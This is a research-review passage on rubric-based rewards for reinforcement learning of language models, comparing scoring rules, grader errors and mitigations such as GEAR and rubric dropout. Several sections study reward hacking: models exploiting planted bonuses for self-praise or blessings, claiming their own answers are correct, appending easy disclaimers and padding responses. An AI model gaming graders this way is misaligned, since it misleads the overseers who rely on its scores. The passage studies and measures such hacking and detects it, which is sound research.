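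For weaker agents, such a rule can hide real progress. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, considered a gate from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, for scoring edits to PowerPoint slides. One agent had added the circle that a task asked for, but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related diagram. The gate would have given it zero. They chose a softer rule:

score = max(0, average of critical items − 0.3 × (1 − average of non-critical items))

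An attempt that meets one of two critical items and half of the non-critical ones scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Non-critical items can only reduce the score, so they cannot make up for a critical failure. Critical items can still compensate for one another. With four critical items, an attempt that misses one but meets every other item scores 0.75, higher than the 0.70 for one that meets all four but no non-critical items.

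### Vetoes

A veto cancels credit when a response has a specified fault. *CARE* (2026) adds items designed to block reward hacking and multiplies the ordinary reward by the pass-or-fail result on each, so violating any one makes the reward zero. *CARE* cites earlier work in which similar vetoes were effective, including a 2025 method based on "rubric anchors". *V-Rubrics* (2026) trains models to describe images faithfully and uses a veto that cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive items when a pitfall is confirmed.

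Multiplying a score by zero lowers it only if it was positive. Under HealthBench's formula, a response that makes a false claim and does nothing else scores −0.4 on the ibuprofen rubric, and this veto would raise the score to 0. For agent safety, *RUBAS* instead gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks a non-negotiable item, and leaves the other dimensions' scores unchanged. This limits the effect of a wrong verdict but lets high scores in other dimensions partly offset a violation.

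### Items that depend on other items

Sometimes an item deserves credit only if another one holds. Praise for using evidence makes little sense if the evidence is false, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, describe a method called GEAR that links such items in a graph. It reduces an item's score when the items it depends on are doubtful:

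adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ × product over linked items j of (pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)λ)

Here pᵢ is the grader's score for the item, pⱼ is the adjusted score of a prerequisite item, and λ is the share of credit the first item keeps if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the item doesn't apply without the prerequisite.

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric had another item, E, for explaining why the rise in blood pressure matters, with A as a strong prerequisite. If the grader scores E at 0.9 but A at 0.3, E's score falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. A hard gate would reduce it to zero. Credit for referring the user to a pharmacist doesn't depend on A, so it stays the same.

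Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same links | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates discard valid credit when the grader makes mistakes. When people had confirmed that the prerequisite was met, GEAR kept 65% of the dependent item's score and hard gates kept 23%. It also matters which items are linked, since linking them at random gave slightly worse medical results than the plain sum.

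This seems to conflict with the ProRubric study, where grouping items improved both scores. One possible reason is that ProRubric's grader gives a single verdict on each group, whereas hard gates on a graph combine separate verdicts, each of which can be wrong.

Part of GEAR's benefit doesn't require a graph. Writing the conditions into the items and using an ordinary sum raised the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Two annotators checked 180 of the links and found 92% valid, but that check doesn't measure how many links were missing. GEAR can't represent alternatives, such as two equally good ways to meet a requirement.

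### The costs of a gate

A strict gate can leave a model with little to learn from. If 5% of its responses pass, about two thirds of groups of eight responses will contain no pass, so all their rewards will be zero. When ProRubric merged each rubric's items into a single group, about two thirds of the response groups had identical rewards, and coverage was lower than with several groups of items.

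Grading errors also matter more when items are required. Yu and colleagues' grader was right on 95.0% of items, but it got every item right in only 87.3% of responses, which had about three items each. If a rubric had ten required items and the grader wrongly failed each one 5% of the time, independently, a flawless response would lose all its credit about 40% of the time.

Lenient errors are also a problem, because a gate increases the reward for fooling the grader on a required item. Suppose Y adds a vague warning and the grader accepts it as meeting item A. Y's score rises from 0.4 to 1 under the first ibuprofen weights, but from 0 to 1 if A is required.

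A gate moves the value judgment from the weights to the choice of what to require. If the clinic required the referral instead of the explanation, X would score zero and Y would win. If it required both, X and Y would both score zero. If Gunjal and colleagues turned their "essential" label into a gate, the language model that wrote the rubric would determine which responses score zero.

With GEAR or Yu and colleagues' method, a developer can change which items are required without regrading. ProRubric's grader gives only one verdict per group, so if the clinic decided that a referral should count even when the response doesn't ask about the user's tablets, it would have to rewrite the group and regrade every response.

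## Training against graders that err and rubrics that leave things out

Every rule for combining items, with or without gates, depends on correct verdicts and a rubric that covers what matters. A better grader would fix undeserved passes, such as credit for a vague warning about painkillers, but it can't fix omissions from the rubric. Suppose a response explains the ibuprofen risk, refers the user to a pharmacist, asks about their tablets and makes no false claim, but runs to 3,000 words, most of them irrelevant. Even a perfect grader would give it full marks, because no item concerns length or relevance.

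Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. To find grading errors, they compared the training grader's verdicts with a stronger panel's verdicts on the same items and responses. To find omissions, they had the panel's models compare responses, first with the rubric and then without it.

### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The training did not use the panel of three models that had tested these graders beforehand.

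Every 25 steps, the model answered 300 test prompts, and the researchers calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited items)

An item is newly credited if the training grader passes it now but failed it at the previous check. Suppose items A, B and C of the ibuprofen rubric are newly credited, and all three panel members reject A. Under the first weights, the exploitation rate is 6/10 = 60%.

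| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel rejected about two thirds of the new credit. For the larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

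Random grading mistakes also produce some undeserved new credit, because a borderline item can fail one check and pass the next, so exploitation doesn't account for all of the starting 39%. The rise from that level is better evidence of exploitation, although the rate can also go up because the model runs out of real improvements to make. In the weak medical run, the panel's score for the model peaked at about step 250, while the training grader's score kept rising.

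HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. In training with the weak grader, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then slipped to 27.7%. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that.

To see what kinds of mistakes the graders made, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a one-sentence description of each of 53,447 undeserved credits and had a smaller model sort the descriptions. The examples in this table are invented but follow the patterns in the paper.

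| Error | Share | The item requires | The response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36% | Three side effects, each with an explanation | Lists three and explains one |
| Treating something implied as stated | 35% | Advice to see a pharmacist, with the reason | Gives the advice but no reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29% | A statement that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | States that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys |

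The weak grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same, so writing better rubric items might help with any grader. About a third of the undeserved credits were for items that combined two or more requirements when the response met only one. Splitting such items would prevent that mistake.

### Which grader biases a model finds

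In ordinary training, a grader has many biases at once and nobody knows a response's true quality, so it is hard to tell which bias a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

R = clean score + α × b

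A language model applied the rubric to produce the clean score. A second grader set b to 1 if the response had a planted feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. In the main experiments, α was 0.5.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one from HealthBench and one from VerInstruct, which tests instruction following. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the feature, and its total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell.

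The hacking began much earlier in some runs than in others. Wang and colleagues relate the timing to how often the feature accompanied good work in the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = (odds that a successful response has the feature) / (odds that an unsuccessful one has it)

If 20% of successful responses and 32% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53.

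| Prompts | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On each set of prompts, hacking began later for features with lower odds ratios. A likely reason is that training reinforces everything in a high-scoring response, so a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common as they do. The pattern held when the researchers changed α to 0.3 or 1, although hacking began earlier with a larger bonus. However, there were only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the feature was too rare for the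 model to find.

Once the model had found a trick, how fast it spread depended on how easy the feature was to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. The format trick also spread much more slowly than the others, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

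The tricks hurt performance. Training on the clean score raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, the scores of some affected models barely fell, perhaps because its grader rewarded the same tricks.

Self-praise can also raise a model's score when no one has deliberately added a bonus for it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a trained model had earned credit by claiming that its answers were correct. When a grader reassessed the responses under instructions not to reward such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may reflect stricter grading in general, since the new instructions also required the grader to quote evidence for each content item it passed.

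A developer who suspects hacking can search the training logs for it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses without seeing the planted bonus. In five of six runs, it placed the start of hacking within 16 steps of the reference point, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step on its own, missed three of the six cases. The comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

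### When the verdicts are right and the response is worse

A better grader did not solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its responses with those of the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. These are the average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

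| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that this happens because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including content. Items of that kind had 90.2% of the weight, while items that check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. A rubric's writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't easily list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

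During training, the share of weight earned on the first kind of item rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share earned on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share earned for safety disclaimers, which are easy to append, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. As a model met more of the items that reward content, its responses tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise, so the trained model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

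This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric. ProRubric reports a similar reversal but attributes it more to the weighted sum.

The judges "without a rubric" also weren't neutral. Their instructions told them to rate completeness, factual correctness, concision, relevance and safety, and to prefer a short accurate response to a long list with several errors. This was in effect a short general rubric that covered what the detailed one left out, and the judges weighed its parts themselves. No human raters made the same comparison. But all three judges agreed on the direction, and a fall in the concision rating from 5.71 to 2.80 is hard to attribute to the instructions alone.

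On HealthBench prompts, the same model's responses grew less, and its overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The smaller fall can't be explained by the 22.5% of its weight that HealthBench gives to errors and unwanted content, because the model had trained on the other rubrics instead of HealthBench's.

The overall rating still fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 with the strong grader and 1.65 with the weak one.

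### The self-internalization gap

Calling three leading models for every item at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the trained model's own probabilities. At each check, the model writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the same model would have been to write those responses without the rubric:

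gap = average of [log P(response given prompt) − log P(response given prompt and rubric)]

Each logarithm is an average per token. The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the responses the model writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it. If the two averages are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the first to −0.6 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap narrows to −0.1.

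In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak graders, the gap stopped narrowing or widened again partway through training. In every run, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the best panel score, while the training grader's score was still at or near its highest at the end. Response length doesn't seem to explain this, because responses grew most in the weak-grader runs, where the gap stopped narrowing.

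For the weak medical grader, the researchers also measured how much panel score a developer would lose by using each signal to decide when to stop training. Across three model sizes, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13%, while stopping at the training grader's highest score lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap was the better guide, but stopping late in these runs did not lower the panel score much.

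The gap can't show whether the rubric leaves something out, because it compares the model with a version of itself that follows the rubric. It keeps narrowing as the model learns the rubric, even a bad one. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap narrowed until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Removing items at random

If training rewards the same item at every step, the model has time to find a shortcut that satisfies it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each prompt's items at every training step, then calculates the usual weighted sum over the remaining items and divides it by their total weight.

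The method grades all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. At the next step, it draws a new selection of items. It always keeps at least three, so it could remove at most one of the four ibuprofen items, but the medical training rubrics were longer, averaging about 30 items.

On average, dropout shrinks every response's lead over its group by the same proportion, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that. The remaining effect is noise, which is greater when a lead depends on fewer items. Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points because of a single item, and another leads by 6 because of six 1-point items. If each item has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3.0 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Dropout therefore makes an advantage less reliable when it depends on a single item, whether the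 response earned that item through a trick or by meeting an important requirement, such as explaining the ibuprofen risk. Yang and colleagues offer this reasoning as an intuition and suggest that future versions could exempt items that should never be dropped.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested them every 20 steps on new prompts from HealthBench Hard and ResearchQA. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the tests. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model reached 31.2% with the stronger judge at about step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores for steps 400 to 600:

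| Model size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains are more convincing than the medical gains. Almost every figure comes from a single run, and the medical gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the 4B run with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1, about the same as with no dropout.

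Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The peak medical scores were 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with 50% dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout in medicine. But using the stronger judge to find that stopping point costs about 20 times as much as using GPT-4o-mini.

If three rubric items repeat the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried Block Dropout, which groups items with similar wording and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point lead comes from the 4B medical runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to less than a point.

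A dropout rate of 60% was too high, leaving the 8B medical model half a point below the one trained without dropout. A method called POW3R did worse still. It gives more weight to informative items, those on which the current group of responses differ, and scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for unchanged weights. This was also a single run, and it left out POW3R's smoothing of the weights over time.

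Both judges applied the test prompts' rubrics, so the experiment measures undeserved credit, not omissions from those rubrics. Dropout can't add missing items, so *RubricArmor* (2026) presents rubric repair before training as a complement to dropout.

### What a fixed list can't measure

No finite list of items can cover every possible idea of quality, and Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a version of this. For any items c₁, …, cₙ, there is a true quality R that varies between responses but satisfies

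covariance(R, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ) = 0

for every choice of weights α. A weighted sum of the items then predicts R no better than a constant guess.

The proof treats each item as a direction in a space where each point is one way of scoring every possible pair of request and response. Weighted sums of n items span at most n dimensions. The space has more than n dimensions, so some direction is perpendicular to all the items, and R can lie along it.

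Suppose a rubric has one item for stating a dose and another for stating how often to take it. A response that states both is good, and so is one that states neither but sends the user to a pharmacist. A response that states only one is dangerous. If all four combinations are equally common, quality has no correlation with either item or with any weighted sum of them.

The theorem covers only weighted sums. In the example, a rule that penalised having exactly one of the two items would predict quality perfectly from the same verdicts, though no formula would help if R were independent of the items taken together. The theorem also lets R be chosen after the items, so it proves that a bad case exists, not that bad cases are common. Gupta and colleagues describe it as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of their usefulness in practice. Chen and colleagues go further,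 concluding that a fixed rubric's chance of matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, but that probability is outside the theorem's scope.

Gupta and colleagues propose having a language model write new criteria for each request. This should help with qualities that matter only for some requests. But each new list is still finite, so the theorem applies to it too. Their claim that adaptive criteria can escape the limit is a conjecture, and it depends on the model generating the right ones.

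### Errors among the best responses

A rubric doesn't have to rank every response correctly to be useful in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the best responses do most of the harm. They start from the standard result that, when training penalizes drift from the original model, a response's optimal probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This multiplier grows exponentially with reward, so high-reward responses dominate.

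Let f convert a response's true quality into the flawed reward it receives, so that f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u. The trained model's average true quality is then

[∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du] / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

With β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 counts about 150 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5. The original model's average quality is 0.5, and a perfect reward raises it to 0.90. The average is still 0.90 if the reward ranks the worse half of responses in reverse order, but it falls to 0.60 if the better half is reversed instead.

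The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the original model's responses are spread evenly over the quality scale. It also assumes that the flawed reward only rearranges the true scores, so responses of equal quality always get equal rewards and responses of different quality never tie. Real rubric rewards break both parts of the last assumption. A grader that favours length gives different rewards to equally good responses, and ties are common. After the training described in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts.

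Zhang and colleagues found that rubrics were worse at telling good responses apart than weaker ones. They had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone and compared the resulting rankings with GPT-4.1's overall preferences. The two agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because ties counted as errors.

GPT-4.1 then compared pairs of excellent responses and added items that separated them. In one medical case, the new item required the response to call for urgent imaging. With items from four varied pairs per prompt, agreement on the stronger model's responses rose to 47.9%. The trained model's win rate on health questions against a stronger model rose from 21.7% to 34.4%, and its HealthBench score rose from 30.0% to 35.1%. Four less varied pairs gave slightly higher agreement, 49.2%, but the model trained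 with them did worse, so accuracy on the best responses doesn't fully explain the gains.

In longer runs, models trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

### Rubrics compared with single scores

Many researchers expect rubrics to resist reward hacking better than a single score does. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes hacking to rewards that compress complex goals into one number, and recommends explicit criteria as one way to narrow the loopholes. *RubricBench* (2026) makes a similar case for yes/no checks. *CARE* also describes rubrics as harder to game, but warns that models can still find new ways to exploit a rubric fixed before training.

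Ordinary GRPO also reduces a rubric to one number, which weakens the argument that rubrics avoid the compression of a holistic rating. A rubric can still help by limiting what earns credit. If no item mentions tone, a strict grader gives no credit for flattery. The same limit means that faults no item mentions, such as padding, go unpenalised, whereas a holistic rating could penalise them.

Chen and colleagues go further and call rubrics structurally superior to single scores, citing Gupta and colleagues' theorem and Zhang and colleagues' results. Neither supports that claim. A single score is a list with one item, so the theorem limits it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' formula applies to any reward, not only those from rubrics. They did find that 5,000 extra responses from stronger models failed to improve a conventional reward model, while rubrics benefited from such responses.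 This is evidence that rubrics need less data, and they note that reward models trained on millions of examples have succeeded.

The training runs by Mahmoud, Wang, Yang and their colleagues used only rubric rewards, so they show that these rewards can be hacked, but not whether this happens sooner or later than with other rewards. To test that directly, researchers could train separate copies of the same model on a rubric reward, a holistic rating from the same grader and a conventional reward model's score, and have people judge the responses throughout training.

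They better support the narrower claim that hacking is easier to locate when each item is graded separately. Mahmoud and colleagues could see that credit for safety disclaimers had more than doubled while credit for avoiding unwanted content had fallen. A developer could respond by rewriting those items or changing their weights.
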